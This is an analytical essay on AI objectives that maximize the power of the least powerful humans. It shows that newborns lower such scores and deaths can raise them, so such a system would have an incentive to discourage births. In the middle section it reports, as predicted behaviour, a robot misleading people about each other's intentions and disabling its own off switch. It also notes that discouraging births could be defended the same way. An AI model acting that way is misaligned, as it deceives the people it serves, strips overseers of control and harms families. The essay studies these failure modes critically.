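# New people under AI objectives that maximize the least human power

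## Measuring human power and putting the least powerful first

Most proposals for what an artificial intelligence (AI) should aim at start from what people want, so the system learns a user's preferences, follows instructions, or earns reward for finishing a task. A smaller group of researchers instead assigns each person a number for their power, meaning how many different goals they could attain, and proposes that an AI act to keep those numbers high. An AI could raise a simple total by making a few people enormously capable, so some of these proposals give most of the weight to whoever has the least power.

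Giving priority to the least powerful becomes awkward when the group can grow. A newborn can attain very little, and the same may be true of someone who has just crossed a border, or of a kind of being that a society has only begun to count. If the score depends mainly on the least powerful member, admitting such a newcomer may lower it, which would give an AI that maximizes the score a reason to keep the newcomer out. Whether that reason holds up under scrutiny depends on the formulas and on how one should compare groups of different sizes.

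### Why reward an AI for human power

Safety researchers expect that acquiring power will be useful to a capable AI system under a wide range of objectives, possibly at people's expense. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that people may also lose control slowly, through many small handovers that each look harmless. To counter these risks, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, have the AI maximize human power. They note that some consequentialists, Kantians and virtue ethicists defend a duty to empower others, especially those with little power.

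They also want to avoid guessing what people want, because preferences change and observed behaviour is not enough to identify them. The AI in their framework, which they call the robot, forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. It needs a list of goals a person might conceivably have, and a model of the world good enough to predict what would happen if the person pursued each one.

### From influence to goals attained

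An older measure is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005 as the capacity, in bits, of the information channel from an agent's actions to the later states of its surroundings. An agent with eight actions has 3 bits of empowerment if each action always leads to a different state, and none if they all lead to the same state. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to increase an estimate of a similar quantity for a user, and scaled the method up to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

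Channel capacity counts every kind of influence, including influence over things nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which an assistant that maximizes empowerment chooses an interface that offers vast control over irrelevant details over one that would let the user attain every goal they might have.

Heitzig and Potham instead count goals attained. They define a possible goal as a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Maria is on the train or all those in which the door is open. Each person's list of possible goals must be wide enough that any course of events fulfils at least one of them.

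For every goal on the list, the robot estimates a number C, which represents how likely the person would be to attain the goal if they were trying. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define C recursively, using a definition that Heitzig and Potham derive from axioms in a 2026 paper. C is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if events have ended without it. Otherwise, C is the average value of C over the states that may come next, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in two steps has C = 0.81. A goal that has an even chance of coming true on the next step, and no chance afterwards, has C = 0.45.

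Heitzig and Potham model the person in this calculation as someone who acts partly from habit, picks better actions more often than worse ones but not always the best, and has expectations about other people that reflect social norms. The person also plans as though the robot might do the worst thing it has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham include this deliberately unrealistic assumption to give the robot a reason to make clear commitments, since the person can stop guarding against whatever the robot rules out.

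Individual power then combines all the goals, with one term for each:

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

Without discounting, a person who is certain to achieve whichever of eight goals they choose has C = 1 for each goal. The sum is 8, so I = log₂ 8 = 3 bits, equivalent to three free yes-or-no choices. Doubling the number of such goals adds one bit.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is above 1 so that reliable prospects count for more than uncertain ones. With ζ = 2, eight goals that each have a one-in-two chance of success add 8 × ¼ = 2 to the sum, which gives 1 bit of power. Someone who faces a single fixed outcome has 0 bits, because one goal on the list is certain to come true and the others cannot. Power can also be negative. If a lottery picks one of eight outcomes whatever the person does, each C is ⅛, the eight squares add up to ⅛, and I is −3 bits. With eight outcomes, power ranges from −3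 to +3 bits, and Heitzig and Potham treat this symmetry as an argument for setting ζ at 2.

More options do not always give a person more power on this measure, because people make mistakes when choosing from a long menu. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot choosing the length of a menu would stop at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β expresses how reliably the person picks the best one. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options, whereas a robot that maximized empowerment would keep adding more.

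Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove, for one robot and one human, that individual power sets a lower bound on empowerment. A person who can attain many goals must therefore have influence, though someone with plenty of influence may still attain nothing. In simulated random environments the two measures were correlated, but the same state scored highest on both only about half the time. They do not claim that any of these quantities is a safe objective by itself, and they mention a companion manuscript on what each would give an AI reason to do, including how an AI that maximizes attainment could exploit the choice of goals on the list.

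### Combining the power of several people

Suppose an AI must choose between two policies that affect three people. The first leaves them with 2, 5 and 5 bits of power, and the second leaves them with 3 bits each.

The *maximin* rule ranks outcomes by the power of the least powerful person. It favours the second policy because its least powerful person has 3 bits rather than 2. The two people with 5 bits don't affect the ranking. *Leximin* is maximin with ties broken by the second least powerful person, then the third, and so on. There is no tie here, so leximin also favours the second policy. If the second policy left people with 2, 3 and 3 bits, maximin would rank the policies equally, but leximin would favour the first because its second least powerful person has 5 bits rather than 3.

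Heitzig and Potham use a smooth relative of these rules, a *soft minimum*. A person with I bits of power contributes 2^(−ξI) to a sum over everyone, and the score is

P = −log₂(sum of 2^(−ξI) over all persons counted)

Each person's contribution to the sum works like a measure of deprivation. At ξ = 1, someone with 0 bits of power adds 1, someone with 1 bit adds ½, and someone with 10 bits adds less than a thousandth. A person with unlimited power would add nothing. Nearly all of the sum comes from the people with the least power. The 2025 paper raises this sum to an exponent and takes the negative as the robot's momentary reward, which ranks single moments in the same order as P.

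The parameter ξ (xi), called *inequality aversion*, sets how heavily P weights the least powerful people. Dividing P by ξ gives a figure that can be compared with the plain minimum. The table applies the formula to the two policies, and its numbers do not come from Heitzig and Potham.

| Rule | 2, 5 and 5 bits | 3, 3 and 3 bits | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (and here leximin) | 2 | 3 | second |
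| Soft minimum P/ξ, ξ = 1 | 1.68 | 1.42 | first |
| Soft minimum P/ξ, ξ = 2 | 1.98 | 2.21 | second |
| Soft minimum P/ξ, ξ = 5 | 2.00 | 2.68 | second |

Unlike maximin, the soft minimum at ξ = 1, the value that Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, accepts one person's loss of one bit in return for a gain of two bits for each of the others. As ξ grows, P/ξ approaches the plain minimum, and the objective rejects this trade. Maximin is therefore a fair approximation of the objective only for large ξ.

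Heitzig and Potham justify their formula with conditions borrowed from welfare economics. It should not matter which person holds which amount of power. The score should rise whenever anyone gains and nobody loses, and people whose power is the same under both options should not affect the choice. Together with continuity, these conditions require a sum in which each person's power is transformed separately. A further condition, the Pigou–Dalton principle, favours transfers from the better off to the worse off, and rules out any transformation that does not flatten as power grows. Heitzig and Potham chose the exponential shape from the remaining candidates. It is convenient because the robot's decisions stay the same if some background risk scales down everybody's chances by a common factor.

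Except for people with very little power, the resulting exchange rates are fairly mild. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, at ξ = 1, taking one option from a person who has many can be offset by giving two more options to someone with equally many, or five more to someone with twice as many.

The rates are deliberately severe for people with the least power. Suppose a robot takes a person's last yes-or-no choice, so that their power drops from 1 bit to 0. At ξ = 1 the sum goes up by ½. Raising one other person's power from 1 bit to any higher level lowers the sum by less than ½, so the robot cannot justify the loss by that person's gain. Heitzig and Potham connect this with the idea of minimal individual rights. As ξ rises, the guarantee holds against gains to more people. Gains to k others who already have at least 1 bit can never outweigh the loss as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1, which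 is one person at ξ = 1, three at ξ = 2 and 1,023 at ξ = 10.

The same inequality also shows when the right fails. Suppose three people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1. If one drops to 0 while the other two rise to 2 bits, the sum stays at 1.5, and if the other two gain any more than that, the score favors the change. In a city of a million people with 1 bit each, ξ would have to be about 20 to ensure that no gains to the others could outweigh the loss of one resident's last choice. Anyone who takes the protection seriously therefore has a reason to want a large ξ, which brings the score close to maximin.

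The robot also weighs present power against future power. It maximizes the expected sum of momentary rewards over time, which depends on two more parameters. A discount factor sets how much weight later power gets. The exponent η (eta), which the 2025 formula applies to the sum over people, makes the robot averse to inequality between moments. For example, in one course of events, two people have 1 and 2 bits of power today and swap places tomorrow. In another, both have 1 bit today and both have 2 bits tomorrow. With ξ = 1, η above 1 and negligible discounting, the first scores higher because the group's aggregate power is the same on both days.

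Finally, the robot picks actions with higher scores more often, to a degree that the designers set, but does not always pick the highest. This is because the measure may miss some aspect of power that a strict maximizer would drive to a terrible level. Heitzig and Potham used the following values in their only experiment.

| Parameter | What it governs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| γ for the human | How much delay lowers the value of a goal | 0.99 |
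| ζ | Preference for reliable attainment | 2 |
| ξ | Inequality aversion between people | 1 |
| η | Inequality aversion between moments | 1.1 |
| γ for the robot | Weight of later human power | 0.99 |
| β for the robot | How strictly the robot maximizes | 5 |

In every example so far the number of people stays the same. A rule for a changing population needs a *critical level*, which is the level of power at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

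### How far the work has got

The experiment took place in a gridworld, a small map of squares on which simulated agents move one step at a time. A single simulated human had the goal of reaching a green square behind a locked door, which only the robot could open. The robot had no information about this goal and treated every open square as a possible one. It learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door, and then step aside so that the human could pass.

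This is encouraging evidence for the measure of individual power, but it provides no evidence about putting the least powerful first. With only one human, the sum has one term, P reduces to ξ times that person's power, and there is nobody to compare them with. The later study by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also includes only one human.

Predictions about how the objective would work among several people so far rest on analysis. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot with a fixed stock of resources to divide it equally between two people, unless power grows very steeply with resources. They also say the robot might mislead people about each other's intentions where false beliefs help them coordinate, and might disable its own off switch if it estimates that it is very useful. Such conduct would follow from the score without anyone programming it. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call it undesirable,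 since it occurs only when it raises total human power. A robot that discouraged births could be defended in the same way if births lowered the score.

The nearest thing to a test with several people comes from a different group. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (first released as *When Empowerment Disempowers*), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put two simulated humans and an assistant into a five-by-five gridworld with movable boxes. The assistant served one human, the user. The researchers measured the empowerment of the other, a bystander, but left it out of the assistant's training. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability, and recorded how often the bystander ended up with less influence than under an assistant that acted at random.

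An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on its abilities. One that inferred the user's goal and worked towards it disempowered the bystander in 49 to 96 percent. The highest rate came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time and used this to clear the user's way. In a milder case, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

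Yang and colleagues then tried an objective that added the two humans' empowerment with equal weight. In the 106 layouts where the earlier assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward was significantly lower. A plain sum gives no priority to whoever has less power, so the soft minimum remains untested even with two people. But the comparison shows how much depends on an objective's *scope*, the set of beings whose power it counts. In many of these layouts, being outside the scope meant losing influence for someone else's convenience, which is why any incentive for an AI to keep newcomers out of its scope matters.

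The population stays fixed in all of these experiments, and Heitzig and Potham call for tests in large settings with real people and for independent attempts to break the whole approach. They also warn that in very large contexts, population ethics (the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people) and the question of who counts as human might cause problems, "just like with any other alignment approach". These problems don't seem limited to very large contexts, because a household robot whose owners are expecting a child already has to compare a family of two with a family of three.

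## What adding one person does to the score

Suppose the expectant parents have 10 bits of power each and their baby will start with 0 bits, like anyone who faces the same outcome whatever they do. An infant's actual power is harder to determine, but 0 is a simple starting value. When the baby is born, the household's minimum falls from 10 bits to 0. The score changes only because there is one more person to count. The robot has taken no power from anyone, and the parents can still attain every goal they could before.

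How far the score falls depends on the rule and on who else is counted. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses a fixed set of humans, so the figures below for growing populations were calculated from its formula and are not the paper's findings.

### Maximin and leximin

Maximin is the easiest case because a list of any length has a smallest number. If the weakest person already counted has m bits and a newcomer has I bits, the new score is the smaller of m and I, so a newcomer can never raise the score. A newcomer with at least m bits leaves it unchanged, and one with fewer lowers it by m − I, however many other people there are.

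This means maximin has no single critical level. Adding a person never makes the outcome better, and it makes no difference if that person's power is at or above the present minimum. A child who will be able to attain a billion goals adds no more to the score than a child who will only match the weakest person alive.

The effect of a newcomer also depends on people the birth doesn't affect. If someone with 3 bits joins two people with 5 and 8 bits, the minimum falls from 5 to 3. But if the objective also counts a stranger on another continent who has 1 bit, the minimum is 1 with or without the newcomer. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, uses a similar example to show that the minimum violates *separability*, the principle that people unaffected by a choice should not influence it. Heitzig and Potham require their own score to satisfy this principle. Tarsney and Thomas (2020),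 in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call the people who would exist either way the background population. Under maximin, one very weak person in that population is enough to keep the score unchanged when anyone with more power is added.

Leximin, as economists usually define it, can't rank populations of different sizes. Endriss, for example, defines it only for two lists of equal length. Suppose one population has two people, with 3 and 5 bits, and another has three, with 3, 5 and 5. The lists match in the first two positions, and the definition doesn't specify whether having no third person is better or worse than having one with 5 bits.

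Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, also compares only groups of equal size, and remarks that an extension would be easy but that the results don't need it. One of those results makes the gap more important than it looks. Sakamoto proves that a ranking must be leximin if it treats people interchangeably and welcomes every gain that costs nobody anything, as Heitzig and Potham's score does, and also meets two further conditions:

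- Copying every member of both groups the same number of times never changes which group ranks higher (*replication invariance*).
- For any gain to a weaker person, there is some smaller loss that cannot outweigh it, however many people bear that loss, as long as they all remain better off than the weaker person.

The last condition protects each person from being outweighed by small gains to any number of others, which is close to what attracts people to a large ξ. If a designer insists on this condition and accepts the rest, the resulting rule cannot compare a world with a birth to a world without one unless someone adds a further principle.

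### Why every newcomer lowers the soft minimum

Under the soft minimum, adding a person always lowers P. A newcomer with I bits adds 2^(−ξI) to the sum inside the logarithm, which is positive for every finite I, and P falls as the sum grows. The momentary reward that Heitzig and Potham used in 2025 also falls, since it ranks single moments in the same order as P.

The size of the fall follows from dividing the new sum by the old one:

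fall in P = log₂(1 + 2^(P − ξI))

P is the score before the newcomer arrives, and ξI is the score the newcomer would have alone. If the two are equal, adding the newcomer lowers the score by exactly 1 bit. If ξI is 10 bits higher than P, the score falls by about 0.0014 bits. If ξI is 10 bits lower, the score falls by just over 10 bits, to almost exactly ξI. The soft minimum therefore behaves much like maximin for very weak newcomers.

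The 2026 version limits how much one new person can damage the score. Heitzig and Potham now require every state of the world to fulfil at least one of a person's possible goals, so nobody's power can be negative and a new person can add at most 1 to the sum. In the 2025 version, a person whose outcome depended on a lottery could have −3 bits of power, which would add 8 to the sum at ξ = 1.

### Axiom P4 and the infinite critical level

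Every birth would still worsen the score with a different ξ or a curve of another shape, because this result follows from two of the axioms that Heitzig and Potham use to derive the formula.

Axiom P2 requires, among other things, that P rise whenever any one person's power rises. Axiom P4, called "Disempowerment Focus", requires that adding an "all powerful" human leave P unchanged, in the limit as that person's power goes to infinity. By P2, a newcomer with finite power gives a lower P than an all-powerful one would. Under P4, the all-powerful newcomer leaves P unchanged, so any newcomer with finite power lowers it.

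Heitzig and Potham adopt P4 because their main worry is disempowerment, not because of anything to do with births. They want the most powerful people to have little weight in the score, falling to none as power becomes infinite. Their proof also needs P4 because it has to cover any number of humans. Without P4, the earlier axioms only establish that P depends on a sum of transformed powers, and the transformation could differ between groups of two and groups of three. P4 forces the transformation to be the same for all group sizes and to approach 0 as power grows.

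The second of these effects fixes the critical level. Before Heitzig and Potham apply P4, their other axioms allow them to add any constant to each person's term. In a fixed group the constant is harmless, because it adds the same total to every option. When the number of people varies, the constant determines who counts as an improvement. Suppose each person contributes

2^(−ξc) − 2^(−ξI)

to a sum that the AI tries to make large. A person with exactly c bits contributes nothing, so c is the critical level. With ξ = 1 and c = 3, someone with 2 bits lowers the sum by ⅛, and someone with 5 bits raises it by 3/32. As c increases, the constant 2^(−ξc) shrinks towards 0, and what remains is the sum that Heitzig and Potham use. P4 thus amounts to an infinite critical level, which no actual person can reach.

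The sum is a form of what Tarsney and Thomas call *prioritarianism*, a family of views that transform each person's level so that gains to the worse off count for more, then add up the results. They let the transformed values be positive or negative, and a life improves the world if its value is positive. In Heitzig and Potham's sum, the value is negative at every finite level of power. Tarsney and Thomas cite defenders of a critical level above zero, which a life must exceed to improve the world, but those defenders have in mind a finite level that good lives exceed.

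The soft minimum also ranks lists of different lengths, which leximin alone does not, though perhaps not in a way anyone would choose. When ξ is very large, P ranks two lists as leximin would if each missing position in the shorter list were filled by a person with infinite power. Two people with 3 and 5 bits therefore rank above three people with 3, 5 and 5 bits, because the missing third person is treated as having more than 5 bits.

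### The price of a larger population

If N people all have I bits, the sum has N equal terms and the formula reduces to

P = ξI − log₂ N

Doubling the population while everyone's power stays the same lowers the score by exactly 1 bit, whatever the values of ξ and I. To offset this, each person would need 1/ξ more bits of power. That is 1 bit at ξ = 1, which doubles the number of goals each person can attain, and 0.1 bits at ξ = 10, which raises it by about 7 percent.

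This happens because the sum adds up shortfalls. Heitzig and Potham note that a negative P can be understood as "negative aggregate disempowerment", and two identical towns contain twice as much disempowerment as one, even if everyone in them is doing well. The soft minimum still satisfies replication invariance, because copying everyone doubles the sums of both options and doesn't change their order. That condition only compares groups of the same size, so it is compatible with any view about whether doubling the population is good or bad.

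The loss of one bit per doubling adds up, because it takes about 33 doublings to get from one person to today's world population. At ξ = 1, 8.3 billion people with 10 bits each score about −23. One person alone in the world with no choices scores higher, at 0. The order reverses once ξ is above about 3.3, since 10ξ then exceeds 33, but Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in 2025. They seem very unlikely to endorse this comparison. They designed the formula to divide power fairly among people who already exist, and in 2026 they strengthened their warning about population ethics, calling such issues "likely to arise".

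### A village of 1,000

A larger population and a weaker one both lower the score, and the two effects are easiest to tell apart in a moderately sized group. Suppose a village has 1,000 people with 10 bits each, so that each of them could attain any of 1,024 goals. The person added is either a newborn with 0 bits or an adult with 10 bits like everybody else.

| | Before | With the newborn | With the adult |
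|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (maximin) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum at ξ = 1 | 0.977 | 1.977 | 0.978 |
| P at ξ = 1 | 0.034 | −0.983 | 0.033 |
| P/ξ at ξ = 10 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |

At ξ = 1, adding the newborn lowers P by about 1.02 bits, while adding the adult lowers it by about 0.0014 bits, roughly 700 times less. The newborn's term in the sum is 1, slightly more than the terms of all 1,000 adults combined. Reducing every adult in the village from 1,024 attainable goals to about 506 would lower P as much as adding the newborn does.

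At ξ = 10, adding the newborn lowers P/ξ by 9 bits, close to the 10-bit drop under maximin, while adding the adult has an effect too small to appear in the table. Raising ξ protects the least powerful people already in the village, but it also makes the score fall much more when a weak person arrives.

The drop in P shrinks quickly if the child gains power. A child with 1 bit lowers P by 0.60 bits compared with the village before the birth, and a child with 5 bits lowers it by only 0.05. A second newborn lowers P by another 0.59 bits, which is less than the first did. Under maximin, the second newborn has no effect because the minimum is already 0.

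### Births among eight billion people

There is always a newborn somewhere in the world. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) puts the 2026 population at 8.30 billion. Voronoi's *As Global Birth Rate Falls, 362,000 People Are Born Daily* (2026) gives 132,390,610 births a year, or about four every second. Both use the 2024 edition of the United Nations' projections.

If newborns are the least powerful people, the world's minimum is always at their level, and one birth more or fewer does not change it. Under plain maximin, an AI would gain nothing by preventing even 99 percent of births, because the remaining infants would keep the minimum where it is. The score would rise only if births stopped almost completely and the youngest children then grew out of their helplessness, and it would rise only to the level of the next weakest person. If someone in a coma also has 0 bits, even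 stopping every birth would not raise the score.

This all-or-nothing effect can occur even in the village. At the global rate of 16 births per 1,000 people a year, the village would have a birth about every 23 days, so if babies have no power for their first year, it would nearly always have at least one powerless baby. A single birth is likely to change the minimum only in a much smaller group, such as the expectant parents' household.

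The soft minimum responds gradually to the number of births. Assume that ξ = 1, that the year's newborns stay at 0 bits all year, and that the other 8.3 billion people have 10 bits each. The table shows how much each score would rise if some of the year's births did not happen, once the last infants from earlier years have grown up.

| Births that do not take place | Rise in P (bits) | Rise in the minimum (bits) |
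|---|---|---|
| One | 0.00000001 | 0 |
| 10 percent | 0.14 | 0 |
| 50 percent | 0.92 | 0 |
| 99 percent | 3.90 | 0 |
| All | 4.12 | 10 |

A single birth barely changes the score, but a policy that affects births everywhere can change it noticeably. A change of 4.12 bits is as large as the fall in P that would result if all 8.3 billion people went from 1,024 attainable goals each to 59. Any family policy, housing policy or medical advance that changes birth rates would therefore affect the score.

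Population growth by itself matters much less. According to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024), the United Nations expects a peak of around 10.3 billion people in the 2080s. If each person's power stayed the same, that growth would lower the score by about a third of a bit. Births lower the score mostly because newcomers are weak at first.

The 4.12-bit drop in the score depends heavily on how much power everyone else is assumed to have. If the other 8.3 billion people had 5 bits each instead of 10, the year's births would lower the score by only 0.6 bits. If 100 million of them had no power at all and the rest had 10 bits, the births would lower it by 1.15 bits, because the newborns would join a large group of people who are just as badly off. Errors in the birth figures matter less. Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*, a Turkish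 newspaper article, reports that Turkey recorded 895,374 births in 2025, while the United Nations projected more than a million for 2026. If births worldwide were overestimated by the same proportion, they would still lower the score by about 3.9 bits.

One birth can matter to the AI's choice even though it barely changes P. The change is small because P depends on the logarithm of a sum over billions of people. But a newborn with 0 bits adds a term of 1 to that sum in any population, and people whose power is the same under two options don't affect which one the AI prefers. At ξ = 1, avoiding one such birth makes up for taking one bit from each of 1,024 people who have 10 bits, both in the village and in the whole world. Under maximin, however, the background population does remove the newborn's effect.

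### When someone leaves

Losing a person can raise the score. If the newborn in the village dies, the sum returns from 1.977 to 0.977 and P rises by 1.02 bits. P rises by the same amount if an adult who has lost all power through illness dies or moves away from a village without the newborn. The maximin score also rises after such a departure, provided that nobody else is equally weak. Under the soft minimum, even the departure of a healthy adult with 10 bits raises the score by 0.0014 bits, because everyone with finite power adds a positive term to the sum.

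The score keeps rising as people die, and when no one is left, the sum is empty and P is infinite. Tarsney and Thomas set aside worlds without people because some theories, such as average utilitarianism, do not evaluate them. An AI that maximizes P over possible futures would need a rule for a world without people, and for every death before it. The score rises in these cases only because the objective drops the dead from the sum. If it instead kept counting them at 0 bits, a death could never raise the score.

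## How much power an infant or an unborn person is given

The largest falls in the village and in the world population came from giving every newborn 0 bits. That is about right for what a baby can bring about today, but individual power, as Heitzig and Potham define it, also covers later goals. The number C for each goal is the discounted chance that the person would ever attain it, so a goal that a child could reach at 20 already counts at birth, though for less.

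### How the discount treats childhood

Suppose an adult can attain any of 1,024 goals right away, which gives 10 bits, and an infant will be able to attain the same goals in 20 years. With a yearly discount factor γ, each goal has C = γ²⁰ for the infant. With ζ = 2 the formula squares that number, and the infant's power is

I = 10 + 40 × log₂ γ

Since γ is below 1, the logarithm is negative. The table shows the infant's power at several discount factors and the effect of adding the infant to the village of 1,000 people with 10 bits each. These are calculations from the published formula, but Heitzig and Potham do not discuss infants.

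| Yearly discount factor | Infant's power (bits) | Fall in the minimum (bits) | Fall in P at ξ = 1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 10 | 0 | 0.0014 |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.0022 |
| 0.95 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 0.094 |
| Infant fixed at 0 bits | 0 | 10 | 1.02 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, a newborn is nearly as powerful as an adult, and adding one barely lowers the score. Worldwide, a year's births lower P by only 0.03 bits if each newborn has 9.4 bits of power, compared with about 1.1 bits if each has 3.9 and 4.12 bits if each has 0. Below a discount factor of about 0.84, the infant has less than 1 bit, because its 1,024 future goals together add less to the sum than one goal that is already true.

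The factor of 0.99 in the 2025 experiment applied to one move in a gridworld, so it doesn't determine how much power an infant would be given. If one step stands for a month, a factor of 0.99 per step leaves the infant with about 3 bits. If a step stands for a day, the adult goals are more than 7,000 steps away and contribute practically nothing. A designer who reused the number without adjusting it to the length of a step could accidentally rate a newborn as powerless instead of nearly as powerful as an adult.

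Heitzig and Potham discount later goals because goals can become irrelevant over time. That makes sense for a plan to open a bakery, which someone may drop before they have the money. It is less convincing for an infant, who has no plans to drop and whose range of options at 20 will be useful whatever they then want. A child may also die before growing up, but C accounts for this separately from the discount. If the chance of reaching 20 is 95 percent, the infant's power falls by a further 0.15 bits, and if the chance is 50 percent, it falls by a further 2 bits. The same newborn would therefore have less power where child mortality is high, and adding the child there would lower the score more.

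The discount would be harmless if it reduced everyone's chances by the same proportion, but infancy delays only the infant's goals.

### When every later state is a goal

The list of goals can matter even more than the discount. Heitzig and Potham worry that a list drawn up separately could be distorted or manipulated, partly because some goals come in many more variants than others. In an appendix they suggest treating every state the world might later reach as a goal. When the possible futures branch like a tree, power can then be calculated recursively. Today's 2^I equals 1, for the current state, plus a sum over the possible next states. Each next state contributes its own 2^I, multiplied by γ^ζ and by the ζ-th power of the chance that the person reaches it when aiming for it.

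Under this version, a long future itself gives a person power. In a very crude model, a person makes no choices until the age of 20, then one reliable yes-or-no choice a year until 80. Without discounting, the newborn and the 20-year-old both have about 61 bits of power, while a 75-year-old with five choices left has 6. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the newborn still has 37 bits and the 75-year-old has 4.8. The least powerful people are then near the end of their lives, and an ordinary birth would leave the minimum unchanged.

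So the formula gives newborns little power if the designers choose a short horizon or a steep discount, but not by itself. There are reasons for and against choosing either.

Heitzig and Potham modelled their measure on the economist Amartya Sen's *capability approach* to welfare, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. Writers who apply it to children value the capabilities a child will have as an adult as well as those the child has now. Sen gives the example of vaccination. A child may not want the injection, but it protects the child's later freedom. A measure with a short horizon would not count this benefit and would also give little value to schooling.

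What a child can do today also matters in this literature, but a long horizon gives it very little weight. Suppose a child has four choices now and will have the adult's 1,024 in 20 years, discounted at 0.99 a year. Taking away all four present choices lowers the child's power by less than 0.01 bits, because the later choices make up nearly all of the total. With a horizon of a few weeks, the same loss would take away all of the child's power. An AI that treats children as almost adult in the calculation would have little reason to resist births, but also little reason to object if somebody ran a childhood entirely for the sake of adulthood. Scoring present and future power separately might avoid this, but it would require choosing one more weight.

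### Adding up each life first

In another appendix, Heitzig and Potham reverse the order of the calculation. The main objective adds up everyone's power at each moment and then combines the moments. The alternative first combines the moments of each person's future into their *lifetime power*, and then combines different people's lifetime power with the soft minimum. A discount factor sets how much a person's later power counts, and they suggest that life expectancy could inform it.

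It would be natural to expect this to solve the problem of infancy, since a few helpless years are a small part of a long life. But the formula for combining moments is another inverse sum. With no discounting, and with both inequality aversion between moments (η) and aversion to uncertainty (ρ) set to 1, lifetime power is

L = −log₂(2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + 2^(−I₃) + …)

with one term for each period. Consider a life of five periods at 0 bits followed by sixty at 10 bits. The five early periods add 5 to the sum and the other sixty add 0.06 in total, so L is about −2.3 bits. The arithmetic average over the same life is 9.2 bits. Five bad periods out of 65 account for almost 99 percent of the sum.

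Part of the gap between −2.3 and 9.2 comes from the length of the life rather than from infancy. The formula adds up shortfalls, and a longer life contains more of them, so even a life of 65 periods at 10 bits each has a lifetime power of only 4.0. For the same reason, a child who dies after the five periods of infancy has a lifetime power of −2.32, slightly higher than the −2.34 of a child who also lives through the sixty good periods that follow. In the main objective, an axiom for moments has a similar effect to axiom P4 for people. It requires that adding a final moment in which everyone has unlimited power leave the score unchanged, so adding one in which power is finite lowers the score.

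Dividing the sum by the number of periods removes the penalty on long lives. The life in the example then scores 3.7 bits, and the child who dies after infancy scores 0. Infancy still removes 6.3 of the 10 bits, and discounting lowers the score further because the bad periods come first. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, the averaged score drops to 1.3 bits. A much lower η helps more. With η = 0.1, and the result divided by η to make it comparable with ordinary bits, the same life scores 8.9 bits, close to the arithmetic average. But η is there to stop the AI from accepting bad years for a person in exchange for good ones, and lowering it weakens that protection for everyone.

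The result also depends on which years of a life are counted. The appendix formula counts only from the present onwards, so a newborn, with infancy still ahead, has −2.3 bits, while an adult with the sixty good periods still to come has 4.1. If the formula covered whole lives, both would have −2.3, since every adult was once an infant, and adding the newborn would not change the score under maximin. Whole lives seem the fairer comparison when the concern is whether somebody gets less out of life than others, although an AI can't change years that are over.

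All this assumes that the momentary measure of power gives an infant 0 bits. If the measure looks 20 years ahead with a mild discount, most of the penalty on infancy disappears even before power is summed over the person's life.

Heitzig and Potham kept the order that combines people first and then time, mainly for practical reasons. It gives them a figure for humanity's power at each moment, which makes it easier to reason about the balance between generations or between humans and AI. The figure can also be used as a reward in training or to set a limit below which the AI must not let human power fall. They add that applied welfare economists usually use the same order, whereas welfare philosophers tend to prefer the opposite.

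### The power of someone who doesn't exist

A birth changes the score by the difference between the newborn's power and the power the objective assigned to that person beforehand. The calculations for the village left the unborn person out of the sum, which in this formula is the same as giving them infinite power. Any actual child has less power than that, so every birth lowers the score.

It seems more natural to assume that an unborn person can attain nothing, rather than everything, and to enter them at 0 bits. Suppose the village's list of people includes a child who may be born. Before the birth, the child adds 1 to the sum. If the child is born with 3.9 bits, P rises by about 0.9 bits, and it rises a little more as the child grows up. A newborn with 0 bits leaves P unchanged, because the child's term was already 1. If an adult with 10 bits dies and stays on the list at 0, P falls by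 1.02 bits. When the objective dropped the dead, a death could raise P by the same amount.

This gets the direction right for deaths but creates a new problem for births. At ξ = 1, turning one listed possible person into an adult with 10 bits takes 0.999 off the sum, while giving unlimited power to all 1,000 living villagers would take off only 0.977. One extra birth would therefore matter more than anything the AI could do to empower everyone alive, and so would each further birth until the list ran out. Someone must also decide which possible people to list. The number of children people could have is enormous, and listing even a small fraction of them would outweigh the living in the sum.

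Setting an unborn person's power to zero is also an assumption, because it equates never existing with living without any choice. Some philosophers deny that the two can be compared, because a person who never exists cannot have a level of anything. Others accept the comparison but disagree about which number to assign.

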